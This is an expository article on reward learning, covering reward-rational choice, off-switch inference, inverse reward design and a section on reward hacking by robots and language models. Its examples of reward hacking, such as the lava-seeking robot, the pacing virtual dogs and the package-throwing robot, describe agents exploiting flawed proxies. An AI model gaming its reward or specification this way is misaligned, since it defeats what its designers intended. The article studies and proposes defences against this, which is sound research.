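# Inferring which task a person means from the specification they choose

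## Treating a task specification as a choice

A task specification is anything a person uses to tell a machine what to do: a rule, a reward function, a demonstration, a correction, a sentence, or the act of switching the machine off. The intended objective is what the person wants, which the specification may express only in part. Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a machine can infer the intended objective from a specification.

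Inference is needed because several objectives nearly always fit the same specification. Suppose someone steers a household robot around a rug to the far side of a room. They may want the robot to keep off the rug at all times. They may only want to keep the rug clean, in which case a robot with clean wheels could go straight across. Or they may not care about the rug and took the long way out of habit. Each of these objectives explains the one path the robot has seen. If the robot has clean wheels and an urgent delivery next week, the objectives will call for different paths, and it will have to act on one of them.

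One line of work treats a person's choice of specification as evidence about the task they mean. The person could have chosen a different path, sentence or button, so a machine can learn from the options they passed over as well as the one they picked. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this idea into a formula that covers many of the known ways of giving a machine a task. The formula needs a model of how people choose, and an experiment with a cartoon dog illustrates what goes wrong without one.

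### Four ways to give a task, and a virtual dog

Michael Littman, a computer scientist known for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), sorts the ways of telling a machine what to do into four kinds. One is writing rules, which can be hard even when the rules are simple. When researchers had non-programmers build if-then programs about a dog and the weather, most had trouble distinguishing between the dog going out while it was raining and the rain starting while the dog was out.

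A person can also write a reward function, which gives each course of behaviour a numerical score, and leave the machine to find behaviour that scores highly. If the designer forgets to include something in the function, the machine's search won't take it into account. Researchers therefore call the function a designer wrote a proxy reward, to distinguish it from the one the designer intends.

A person can demonstrate a task instead of writing a reward function for it. The machine then searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior would have been a good choice, an approach usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Too many reward functions qualify, however. A function that gives full reward to exactly the demonstrated movements and none to any others can be built for any demonstration, but the machine learns nothing useful from it. In the last option on Littman's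 list, the person watches the machine learn and gives each reward by hand, which is slow but requires neither a formula nor a demonstration.

Specifications differ in how much of the machine's possible behavior they cover. Rules prohibit some behaviors, a demonstration identifies one good behavior, and case-by-case rewards score the behaviors that the machine happens to try. Only a reward function scores every possible behavior, and the designer has checked only a few of those scores.

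Giving rewards one at a time seems to leave the least to interpretation. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) studied this method using a cartoon dog on a grid of nine tiles. A path runs from the bottom left corner up the side and along the top to the dog's house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are garden. The researchers hired 39 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's market for small online jobs, and told them to train dogs to reach the house by the path, stay out of the garden, and eventually do so on their own. Each person watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

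People generally rewarded steps along the path and punished steps into the flowers. A dog that only maximises reward would walk up the path to collect rewards, return to the start through the garden despite two punishments, and repeat the loop. Each lap earned +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 trainers gave feedback that made the lap's total reward positive. Only one gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

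Some trainers' rewards allowed an even simpler loop. Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) and found that 16 of the 39 trainers rewarded more or less any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. For illustration, suppose each path step earns 0.5, entering the house earns 1, and the dog values each reward at nine tenths of one that comes a step sooner. Pacing back and forth on the path forever is then worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5. Going into the house is worth only 1 and ends the game, so the dog's best policy is never to go in.

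Few of these trainers had misunderstood the task. Eleven of the 16 mentioned the house when they described it in their own words beforehand. The trainers also expected a dog to look far enough ahead to exploit their rewards, since 35 of the 39 said that a dog would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing. Ho and colleagues favour the explanation that people use rewards as comments. A trainer gives a biscuit to mean "that was right", and expects the dog to take it that way rather than try to earn as many biscuits as possible.

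Their strongest evidence comes from a later experiment in which 180 people trained dogs that actually learned from the feedback, over ten rounds, for a bonus that depended on the result. The dogs were controlled by six different algorithms, four that maximised reward and two that treated each reward as a signal about which behaviour the trainer had in mind. Every type of dog learned to keep to the path, but only those that treated rewards as signals learned the whole task, which included going to the house. The others went back and forth to collect more rewards, and trainers did not cut their rewards for the intermediate steps even though they could see this happening. All six algorithms were able to learn the task, since in simulation they did so under a fixed scheme that punished retreat and gave a large reward at the door.

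Some trainers do reduce their rewards as the learner improves. When Ho and colleagues had people train a dog that improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did, the rewards shrank as it got better, and after seven perfect days the average value of the long lap no longer differed detectably from zero. Even then, trainers kept rewarding the intermediate steps, and one who was thinking in incentives could have made the lap a clear loss. The study used tiny grids and online workers, and a professional dog trainer might do better. Still, given the pacing dogs, it is hard to conclude that people mean their rewards as literal quantities to be maximized.

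### From a pick to a belief

The dogs that succeeded had a model of their trainer. One version started by treating 2,592 possible target behaviours as equally likely. After each treat or scolding, it raised the probability of the behaviours for which a trainer would have responded that way. Reward learning updates the probabilities of possible objectives in the same way.

A trajectory, written ξ, is a full sequence of the machine's states and actions from the start to some fixed end. A reward function r gives each trajectory a number. The learner keeps a list of candidate objectives, meaning the reward functions it considers possible, and gives each a probability. The probability before it sees the specification is the prior, P(r). The probability afterwards is the posterior, P(r | c), where c stands for the specification that the person picked. Bayes's rule connects them:

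P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Z

Z is the sum of P(c | r) · P(r) over all the candidates, and it only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The remaining term, P(c | r), is the probability that the person would have given this specification if they wanted r. It raises the probability of objectives that would have made the specification likely and lowers the probability of those that would have made it unlikely.

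All this assumes a fixed r to find. People who build things often discover what they want by looking at what they have just built, so for them the assumption is false over any long period. It seems a tolerable simplification for one task at one moment.

The learner needs P(c | r) for demonstrations, sentences and shoves. Researchers had mostly supplied a separate model for each, but Jeon and colleagues build all of them from the same two parts. The choice set, C, is the set of options the person picked from. The grounding, ψ, maps each option to the machine behaviour it stands for. The learner needs the grounding because a reward function scores only trajectories. It can't score the words "do not go over the water" or a thumb on a button, so the learner has to translate these into something the robot would do.

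With both in place, the model of the person is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the choice set. In words, the person tends to pick options whose behaviour scores well on the objective they have in mind, and the tendency grows exponentially with the score. The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At 0 they pick at random, and at large values they almost always pick the best option. Where an option fits many trajectories, as a sentence usually does, the learner puts in the average reward across them. Jeon and colleagues call any feedback that this formula can model a reward-rational choice, and they describe the choice as implicit when nobody laid the options out in front of the person.

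They go through the known feedback types (kinds of specification) one by one. Six of them look like this:

| Feedback type | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the point to which the push moves it |
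| Off | Press the button, or leave it alone | Press: the trajectory so far, then standing still to the end. Leave: the planned trajectory |
| Language | Every instruction that makes sense in the setting | An even spread over the trajectories that fit the words |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in the training environment when it optimises that function |

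Only the comparison has a visible choice set. In the other rows, the learner has to assume one. This lets the learner infer a lot from a single demonstration, because a person who demonstrates a route has in effect chosen it over thousands of alternatives that no one could have listed for them. The method's weakness, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the learner may assume the wrong set and draw the wrong conclusion.

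The correction is the most complicated specification to interpret. A person shoves the robot's arm a few centimetres at one instant, and the learner must decide which full trajectory the shove stands for. It chooses the trajectory that passes through the shifted point, keeps the original start and end, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original plan. Its measure of closeness links neighbouring moments, so the path curves smoothly out to the shifted point and back instead of jumping.

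The table also explains why a learner infers different things from different specifications. The probabilities in the formula depend only on differences in reward between options, so the learner can't infer the value of anything the options share. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must get past a rug. In their comparison, both trajectories end at the goal, and one of them crosses the rug. The person's answer rules out every objective on which walking on the rug is good, but gives no information about whether the goal is worth reaching. A demonstration of the same route does give that information, because the person could have gone somewhere else. A correction does not, because every push leaves the end of the path in place.

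Reward and punishment also fit this scheme, with the person choosing between them. A reward stands for what the robot just did, and a punishment stands for what the person had expected it to do. The learner therefore takes a punishment as evidence that the person had something better in mind, and it has no reason to accumulate rewards.

Even the state of a room can count as a choice. If a carpet on the shortest path to the door is pristine, the people who live there have been walking around it, and a robot that never saw them do so can infer that it should too. Milli's (2022) dissertation, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, generalizes this idea and treats writing down an objective as just one of many ways people give information about it.

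### An off switch, worked through

Take a robot that is about to cross a strip of lava to reach a goal. The goal is worth 2. The learner has two candidate objectives: under A the lava costs 4, and under B it costs 1. Continuing is therefore worth −2 under A and +1 under B. If the person switches the robot off it stands where it is for the rest of the time, which is worth 0 either way. Set β to 1 and give A and B even odds. With only two options the formula shrinks to

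P(off | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (value of continuing − value of stopping)))

The person presses the button. The probability of that was 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, under A and 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 0.27, under B.

| Objective | Value of continuing | Prior | P(off) | Prior × P(off) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lava costs 4 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| B: lava costs 1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

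One press lifts A from 0.50 to 0.77. (A robot that gave the objectives even odds and averaged over them would have stopped by itself, since crossing was worth −0.5. Take it that this one was carrying out an older plan.)

Any off switch would have stopped this crossing, but the inference also changes how the robot behaves elsewhere. Its expected cost of lava has risen from 2.5 to about 3.3. In another room, where it could go around the lava at an extra cost of 3, it would have crossed before the press and will now take the detour. Jeon and colleagues note that earlier work had not spelled out how a robot might learn a reward function from the off switch. The press is only one bit, but the choice set makes it informative, because the learner knows that the person could have left the button alone.

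The same reasoning applies if the person leaves it alone. The chance of that is 0.12 under A and 0.73 under B, so an undisturbed crossing lowers the probability of A to 0.14. This holds only if the person was watching and could reach the button. If they were out of the room, they made no choice, and the learner should conclude nothing.

### Why this formula, and what beta does

Economists and psychologists have modelled choices with this exponential form, called the Boltzmann distribution, since the 1950s. Long use is a weak justification, so Jeon and colleagues derive the form from an assumption about the person. They use Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. They assume that the person falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Many different choice patterns would produce that average, so the learner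 has to pick one.

Suppose a person chooses among three options worth 2, 1 and 0, and gets 1.5 on average. They might pick the best option half the time and the middle one half the time, or the best three-quarters of the time and the worst otherwise. The first pattern assumes that they never pick the worst option, and the second that they never pick the middle one, but the average supports neither assumption. The principle of maximum entropy avoids such assumptions by selecting the most spread-out pattern that has the right average. Here that gives probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, which is the Boltzmann distribution with β at about 0.83.

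The general proof is short. Maximise the entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), subject to the probabilities adding up to one and the expected reward being the best reward minus ε. Attach a multiplier β to the constraint on reward and a multiplier λ to the constraint on the sum, and set the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero:

−log P(c) − 1 + β · r(ψ(c)) + λ = 0

Solving for P(c) shows that it is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where β depends on how far the person falls short. β is infinite for a person who never falls short, zero for one who picks at random, and negative for one who does worse than random.

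The derivation makes the formula the right default for a learner who knows how good a person's choices are on average but nothing about the pattern of their mistakes. Often the learner does know something about the pattern. A third of Milli's dissertation is about people who break the formula's assumption, including people who choose in order to teach, like the dog trainers, and people who give in to temptation. The derivation also differs slightly from the way the formula is used, because it fixes the shortfall, whereas the update holds β the same for every candidate objective. In the lava example, a β of 1 means an average loss of 0.24 for a person with objective A and 0.27 for a person with objective B. This difference is harmless, but it could matter in other cases.

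The choice of β matters more than either of these points, because it decides how far the learner moves. Here is the posterior on A after one press of the off switch, with everything else unchanged:

| β | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior on A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

When β is zero, the learner treats the button press as random and learns nothing from it. As β grows without limit, the formula becomes a set of hard constraints, and the learner keeps only the objectives under which the person's option was at least as good as every other option in the choice set. Under B, continuing was better than stopping, so B's probability goes to zero and no later evidence can raise it. Much of the early work in the field used this version because it is easy to compute. But if B is the person's true objective and they pressed the button by accident, the learner has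 ruled out the correct answer.

β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, since doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability the same. A value that suited one robot and one reward scale therefore can't be assumed to suit another.

### Several signals at once

People seldom leave it at a single specification. They demonstrate, then correct, then lose patience and reach for the switch. If the signals are independent once the objective is given, the learner multiplies their probabilities:

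P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) · P(c₂ | r) · … · P(cₙ | r)

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and β, so a clumsy push can count for less than a careful comparison.

In the lava example, after the press, someone shows the person two trajectories that both reach the goal, one through the lava and one by a detour with a time penalty of 1.5. The person picks the detour. The detour is worth 0.5 under both A and B, while the lava route is worth −2 under A and +1 under B. With β at 1, the probability of choosing the detour is therefore 0.92 under A and 0.38 under B. Together, the press and this choice bring the probability of A to 0.89.

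That number understates the gain, because the comparison can distinguish between candidates that the off switch cannot. Suppose there is also a candidate C, under which the goal is worth nothing and the lava carries a penalty of 2. Continuing is worth −2 under both A and C, so pressing the off switch, however often, cannot tell them apart. If the three candidates start at a third each, one press puts A and C at 0.43 each and B at 0.13. Both trajectories in the comparison reach the goal, so the goal's value cancels out and only the lava penalty affects the choice. The chance of choosing the detour is 0.92 under A and 0.62 under C. After the person chooses it, A is at 0.56, C at 0.37 and B at 0.07.

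Multiplying the signals' likelihoods is valid only if the signals are independent. Three button presses in a row by a frightened person are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. When the person can choose which type of feedback to give, that choice (the meta-choice) also depends on the objective, and simple multiplication ignores this evidence.

Jeon and colleagues combine signals in this way on a simulated robot arm that has to balance efficient movement against its distance from a table and from a person. They consider 1,371 ways of weighting those three concerns and use the hard-constraint version, in which each signal rules out some of the weightings. The arm's designer begins with a proxy reward that weights all three equally and gives the right movement in both training set-ups. Many other weightings would have given the same movement there, but some of these produce quite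 different and unwanted movements in two new set-ups. The arm then proposes an inefficient trajectory that keeps too close to the table, and the person replaces it with a better one. This correction rules out the weightings that would sacrifice efficiency to stay near the table. After one further signal, a single comparison, every remaining weighting gives the right movement in all four set-ups. Jeon and colleagues worked out the person's answers from weights they had fixed in advance, so the example illustrates the calculation but doesn't test how people behave. It does give a fair picture of how the designer's reward function determined the right movement in the set-ups the designer had looked at but left it open in the others.

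## Inferring the intended goal from a reward function someone wrote

The designer of a reward function chooses rewards that produce good behaviour in the few settings they have checked. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed that a robot should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it based on the settings the designer had in mind.

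"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass, and it works wherever she tries it. Then the robot meets lava and drives straight in. The reward function has no penalty for lava because Alice never considered it, not because she thought it was harmless.

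Alice would avoid this mistake if she programmed the driving directly, but designers can rarely do that. Hadfield-Menell (2021) points out in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that nearly every program that turns camera images into motor commands does nothing of interest. Designers therefore write a goal for an optimiser, much as programmers write readable code for a compiler. But a stronger optimiser pursues a faulty goal more effectively, so better optimisation will not fix Alice's mistake and may make its effects worse.

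### The reward design problem and its inverse

Satinder Singh and colleagues posed the reward design problem in 2010. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, it has four parts:

- the true reward function r*, which the designer has in mind but cannot write down exactly
- a world model M̃, which is the environment where the designer expects the robot to work (its states, the available actions and their effects) without any rewards
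- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- an agent model π(ξ | r̃, M̃), the probability that a robot optimising the proxy r̃ follows trajectory ξ in that environment

The designer's task is to choose r̃ so that the robot's behaviour in M̃ earns a lot of true reward. Singh and colleagues were interested in robots that plan badly. The best proxy for such a robot can differ from the true reward because it makes up for the bad planning. In Alice's case, the robot plans well but the designer makes mistakes.

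In inverse reward design, the robot has to infer the true reward, r*, from the reward function Alice wrote. It also has the world model, the set of proxies, the agent model and a space of possible true rewards. The task resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the robot observes a reward function instead of behaviour.

The central assumption is that the better a proxy reward makes the robot behave in the training environment, as judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write it. The robot's behaviour in other environments doesn't affect the choice, because the designer wasn't considering them.

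To turn this into a formula, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take every reward function to be a weighted sum of features. A feature is something the robot can count along a trajectory, such as steps taken or cells of grass crossed. Write φ(ξ) for the list of counts and w for the list of weights, so that the reward is w·φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote, and φ̃ the average counts that a robot optimising w̃ would produce in training. Then

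P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where w is a candidate for the true weights and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy that Alice could have written. This is the proxy-reward case of the general choice formula that Jeon and colleagues published later, and Bayes's rule turns it into a posterior as before.

### Alice's robot, worked through

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target, a dirt route of seven steps and a grass route of five, three of them on grass. Each step has a penalty of 1. Alice could give each grass cell an extra penalty of 0 or 1 and each lava cell an extra penalty of 0 or 10, which makes four possible reward functions. The same four are the candidates for what she wants. They start with equal probability, β is 1, and for simplicity the robot always takes the best route under whatever function it has.

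Alice writes a cost of 1 for grass and leaves lava at 0. In training, that sends the robot along the dirt.

| Candidate objective | Dirt route | Grass route | P(what Alice wrote) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 1, lava costs 10 | −7 | −8 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Grass costs 1, lava costs 0 | −7 | −8 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Grass costs 0, lava costs 10 | −7 | −5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Grass costs 0, lava costs 0 | −7 | −5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

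Two of the four functions produce the dirt route and two produce the grass route. The probability at the top of the fourth column is therefore exp(−7) / (2·exp(−7) + 2·exp(−8)), or 0.37.

The robot is now fairly sure that Alice minds about grass, since the probability of that has gone from 0.50 to 0.86. Its belief about lava has not moved. No trajectory in training touches lava, so two objectives that differ only in the lava weight give every training trajectory the same reward. They have the same numerator and the same Z, and both cancel when the robot compares them:

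P(w₁ | w̃, M̃) / P(w₂ | w̃, M̃) = P(w₁) / P(w₂)

If the robot had started out thinking lava was three times as likely to carry a penalty as not, it would still think so.

The result would be the same if Alice had written a lava penalty of 10. Her function enters the formula only through φ̃, the behaviour it produces in training, and that behaviour is the dirt route either way. The result is right for a zero that Alice left in place without thinking, but it is less convincing for a 10, because a designer who enters a penalty for something she has never tested probably means it, and the model does not use that information.

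Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say more broadly that a robot should treat two reward functions as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in training. Their formula gives exactly that result only when the two objectives agree on how much better or worse each training trajectory is than the others. Suppose one candidate sets the penalty for grass at 5 per cell and another sets it at 1. The dirt route is better under both, but crossing the grass would be a much worse mistake under the first, so a designer with that objective is more likely to write a reward function that keeps the robot off the grass. The probability of what Alice wrote is 0.50 for a penalty of 5 and 0.37 for a penalty of 1, which makes the larger penalty somewhat more likely relative to the smaller.

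The robot is now on a map where the short route takes four steps, one of them through lava, and the way round takes eight. Under Alice's function as written, crossing is worth −4 and going round −8, so a robot that takes it literally crosses. The robot that made the inference gives lava an extra penalty of 5 on average, which makes crossing worth −9, so it goes round.

That result depends on the list of candidates. If the list also included equally probable objectives on which lava is worth +10, the average value of lava would be zero again, and a robot that maximises average reward would cross the lava however uncertain it was. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with worst-case planning, which scores each plan by the lowest reward it gets under any candidate objective.

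### Computing the normalising constant

Computing Z takes one line of arithmetic with four proxies and two routes, but it is the main obstacle in a realistic problem. To add one proxy to the sum, the robot has to solve a complete planning problem to find out how it would behave if it optimised that proxy. With fifty features and only two possible weights for each, there are about 10¹⁵ proxies.

The robot can't leave Z out, because Z differs from one candidate objective to the next. For example, a candidate that gives every trajectory 100 extra points makes the exponential enormous whatever Alice wrote, so without Z it would beat every other candidate. Dividing by Z removes this advantage, because every proxy she could have written instead would also have earned the extra 100 points.

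Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies, plans for each of them, and adds up the results in place of the full sum:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β · w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β · w·φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the list of counts from optimising sampled proxy i, and φ_w is the list from optimising the candidate w itself. They added the φ_w term because they found it helped. It probably helped because a small sample may contain no proxy that scores well under w, which would make Alice's function look better for w than it is.

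The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β · P(w)

The expression in brackets is the probability that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard model of demonstrations, gives to a demonstration with counts φ̃. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as observing β such demonstrations. So the robot works out what it would do in training under Alice's function, then learns as if she had demonstrated that behavior β times. It uses a larger β if it assumes she is better at designing rewards.

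On Alice's map with β at 3, this means three imaginary drives along the dirt. Inference from these drives gives a probability of 0.996 that grass carries a penalty, and the exact calculation gives 0.997. The two methods won't always agree so closely, but the substitution makes sense because inverse reward design treats a proxy only as a statement about which behaviour is good in training.

### Lavaland

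Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The true objective is to reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. They compared a robot that optimises the proxy literally with robots that use either approximation to infer the true reward. For each robot, they measured the share of test runs in which it entered lava.

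In two proof-of-concept conditions, the robot has ready-made features for the terrain. One tests for side effects. The robot has an indicator for each terrain type, including lava, but no training map contains lava, so training gives no evidence about how the reward function should weight it. The other tests for reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. The robot has two terrain sensors whose readings always match in training. On the test maps, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A robot that takes its reward function literally heads for the lava if the function relies on the second sensor. A robot that infers the intended goal has no more reason to trust one sensor than the other, and under worst-case planning it goes to terrain that both sensors read as the target.

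The two harder conditions remove the lava indicator. Each terrain instead produces a noisy reading of fifty numbers. The designer has forgotten that lava might exist and wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer takes 1,000 sample readings from the three known terrains and fits a linear function that predicts these rewards from the raw numbers. In the other, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the rewards to the labels. In both versions, the score for a lava cell is essentially arbitrary.

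The robots that inferred the true reward reliably avoided lava in the proof-of-concept conditions, and they entered it less often than the literal robot in the harder conditions too. The results are published as a bar chart, without exact figures in the text. The pattern was much the same with raw readings as with ready-made features, but every robot did considerably worse with classifier labels. The classifier had to give every lava cell a label, and on most maps there was a fair chance that it labelled at least one as the target. Labelling also transforms the readings in a nonlinear way that a linear reward function cannot easily represent, which makes the inference harder.

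These results show that the calculation does what the theory predicts, but they are weak evidence that it would work in practice. The only measure was whether a robot entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The only comparison was with a robot that took the reward function literally, so it is unclear whether a simple rule against unfamiliar terrain would have done as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They also chose their planning method by trying several in the proof-of-concept conditions and keeping the best.

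The experiments in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) did not use reward functions from a real designer. The proxies were random weights in the proof-of-concept conditions, and the researchers set the target rewards themselves in the harder ones. A conference reviewer asked to see the method applied to a realistic problem with a reward that came from a person.

### One reward function per environment

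Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, put people in Alice's position. Reward designers often adjust the weights until the robot behaves well in one environment, find that this has spoiled its behaviour in another, and go back and forth. Their method instead lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, without worrying whether the functions agree. The robot then infers one objective behind all of them.

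Suppose again that each step has a penalty of 1 and Alice has to choose the extra penalty for a cell of grass. On one map, crossing three cells of grass saves two steps, and she wants the robot to go around, so any penalty above 2/3 works. She writes 5. On another map, crossing three cells saves six steps, and she wants the robot to cross, so any penalty below 2 works. She writes 0.1. Each number fails on the other map, and their average, 2.55, fails on the second. But if the robot treats both numbers as evidence about one objective, it can infer that the penalty is between 2/3 and 2, and any value in that range works on both maps.

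The full method uses soft limits. Ratner and colleagues apply the designer model from inverse reward design to each environment and multiply the probabilities, which assumes that Alice writes each function independently of the others. They estimate each normalising constant by sampling, and the robot then plans with the average of the posterior. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) similarly keeps a region of acceptable weights. The method starts from a description of the task and narrows the region by asking the person to choose between alternatives.

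Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people on Mechanical Turk for a study with five grid maps, none of which contained all the types of terrain. On each map, participants saw the route that a hidden true reward produces and moved sliders until the robot took that route. Everyone did the task once with a separate reward function for each map and once with a single function for all five. The researchers then measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible route, on 100 new maps. A second study asked 60 people to do the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a vase, a table, and a person's head and torso.

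On average across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. On the grid maps, the mean ease rating was 2.35 for the single function and 5.49 for separate design. Everyone in that study had done the separate version first, so any benefit from practice should have favoured the single function.

Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single functions, to check whether separate design did better only because it included the inference while the single functions were taken literally. This lowered regret, but it stayed significantly higher than with separate design. The drop may be the more important result for inverse reward design as a whole, because people had written these functions, and treating them as evidence of the intended goal worked better than taking them literally.

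Three further grid-map studies, with 80 people each, tested when separate design helps. On average its advantage was smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. The two methods performed about equally with two terrains, because the trade-off was trivial, and with all five, because each map was as hard as the whole problem. When the number of maps varied, separate design kept its lead in regret and ease of use, but its time saving was significant only with five maps, not with three, seven or nine.

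People finished faster on maps where many functions gave the right route, but such maps reveal less about the intended goal because a person could have settled on any of those functions. Maps where few functions worked took longer but led to lower regret later.

The participants were always shown the right route, whereas a real designer has to decide what the right route is. The studies therefore show that people can express a known behaviour more easily one environment at a time, but not how well the inference works when designers are unsure what they want.

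### What the robot has to know beforehand

The robot can interpret Alice's function only if it knows where she tried it. Suppose it wrongly believes that she also tried the function on the map with the lava shortcut. Her function sends the robot through the lava there, so it would conclude that she had seen this and approved. With β at 1, the probability that lava carries a penalty of 10 would drop from a half to about one in 400. A mistaken record of the training environments can make the robot confident about the very thing its designer overlooked. A missing entry is less dangerous, since it only leaves the robot more uncertain than it needs to be.

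*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the proxy, the reward function a designer writes, as independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. This assumption makes proofs easier, but it excludes designers who tune the function to what they see in the environment.

The list of candidate rewards matters at least as much. If training provides no evidence about something, as with lava, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the robot's caution comes entirely from whoever decided which reward values for lava were possible. A reviewer asked what to do about the prior, and there is no general answer. The list also has to contain something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives terrain as red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of these three values rewards the target and penalises both grass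 and lava correctly, in which case inference over such sums cannot find the intended reward.

The same problem arises with longer tasks. An ordinary reward function scores one state and action at a time. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that such functions can express less than a pair of functions, one scoring the choice and order of subtasks and the other scoring how the robot carries them out. If a person cares which subtask comes first, a robot that considers only ordinary functions may find none that matches what they want.

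Finally, the robot needs a value for β, which represents how reliably it thinks its designer chooses a good reward function. As with the off switch, a higher β moves the robot's belief further, but here this applies only to what Alice tested. Raising β from 0.5 to 5 lifts the probability that grass is costly from 0.70 to above 0.999, while the probability that lava, which she didn't test, is costly stays at 0.5. The model also treats her errors as random and independent, although real designers can make the same mistake every time.

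### Reward functions written by or for language models

Reward functions for language models are rarely written by one person, as Alice's was. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers build them from human annotations, labels by other AI systems, or programs that check answers. High scores go with real quality early in training, but this connection breaks down once the model produces outputs unlike those the scores were based on, much as Alice's reward function fails when her robot reaches the lava. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still lists inverse reward design among the remedies for reward hacking, along with averaging several learned reward models. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also aims to distrust the proxy where it is likely to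 be wrong, and does so by weakening learning there.

It is harder to say how the inference would work when the reward function is learned from people's labels. Someone who labels an answer is not choosing a reward function from a set of alternatives, and nobody deliberately chose the function that results from thousands of labels. The researchers would need to model the labellers and the examples they saw, instead of Alice.

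The idea applies more directly to the instructions people write. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as the proxy and the user's intention as the true reward. The difference between them consists of unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user rejected without recording them. Under inverse reward design, it would also matter which situations the user was picturing when they wrote the prompt.

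Language models also write reward functions. Eureka (2023) has a model write reward code for a simulated robot, trains the robot on it, and returns the numerical results to the model for another attempt. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) restates the reward design problem for this setting as finding the reward function whose trained behaviour best matches a given instruction. One of the paper's instructions is for a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The robot trained on Eureka's reward function got the package to the target, but threw it instead of pushing it.

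A robot that applied inverse reward design to Eureka's function would wrongly infer that somebody wanted the package thrown. It would assume that the behaviour the function produces in training is good, and that behaviour is throwing. The assumption fails because Eureka's revisions aren't based on the behaviour itself. The model that revises the code receives only success rates and similar statistics, which can be the same for a throw and a push.

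Lee and colleagues' system closes this gap by having GPT-5 watch videos of the trained robot, note which parts of the instruction the robot fails to follow, and revise the reward code, for five rounds. On four humanoid tasks, its robots succeeded about as often as Eureka's and, according to another language model, GPT-4.1, followed the instructions more closely. On twelve simpler tabletop tasks, both systems did well. The system finally returns the single best reward function it found, with no distribution over what the person might have meant. In a situation that the simulator never contained, a robot using that function would be no better prepared than Alice's robot in front of the lava.

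## What the kind of feedback reveals

Someone who sees a robot heading for lava can usually switch it off, push it onto another path, or tell it to turn. We can interpret each of these with the general choice formula, but the formula leaves out the person's choice among them, which depends on what they want. A person who switches the robot off when they could have pushed it around the lava probably doesn't care much whether it reaches the other side.

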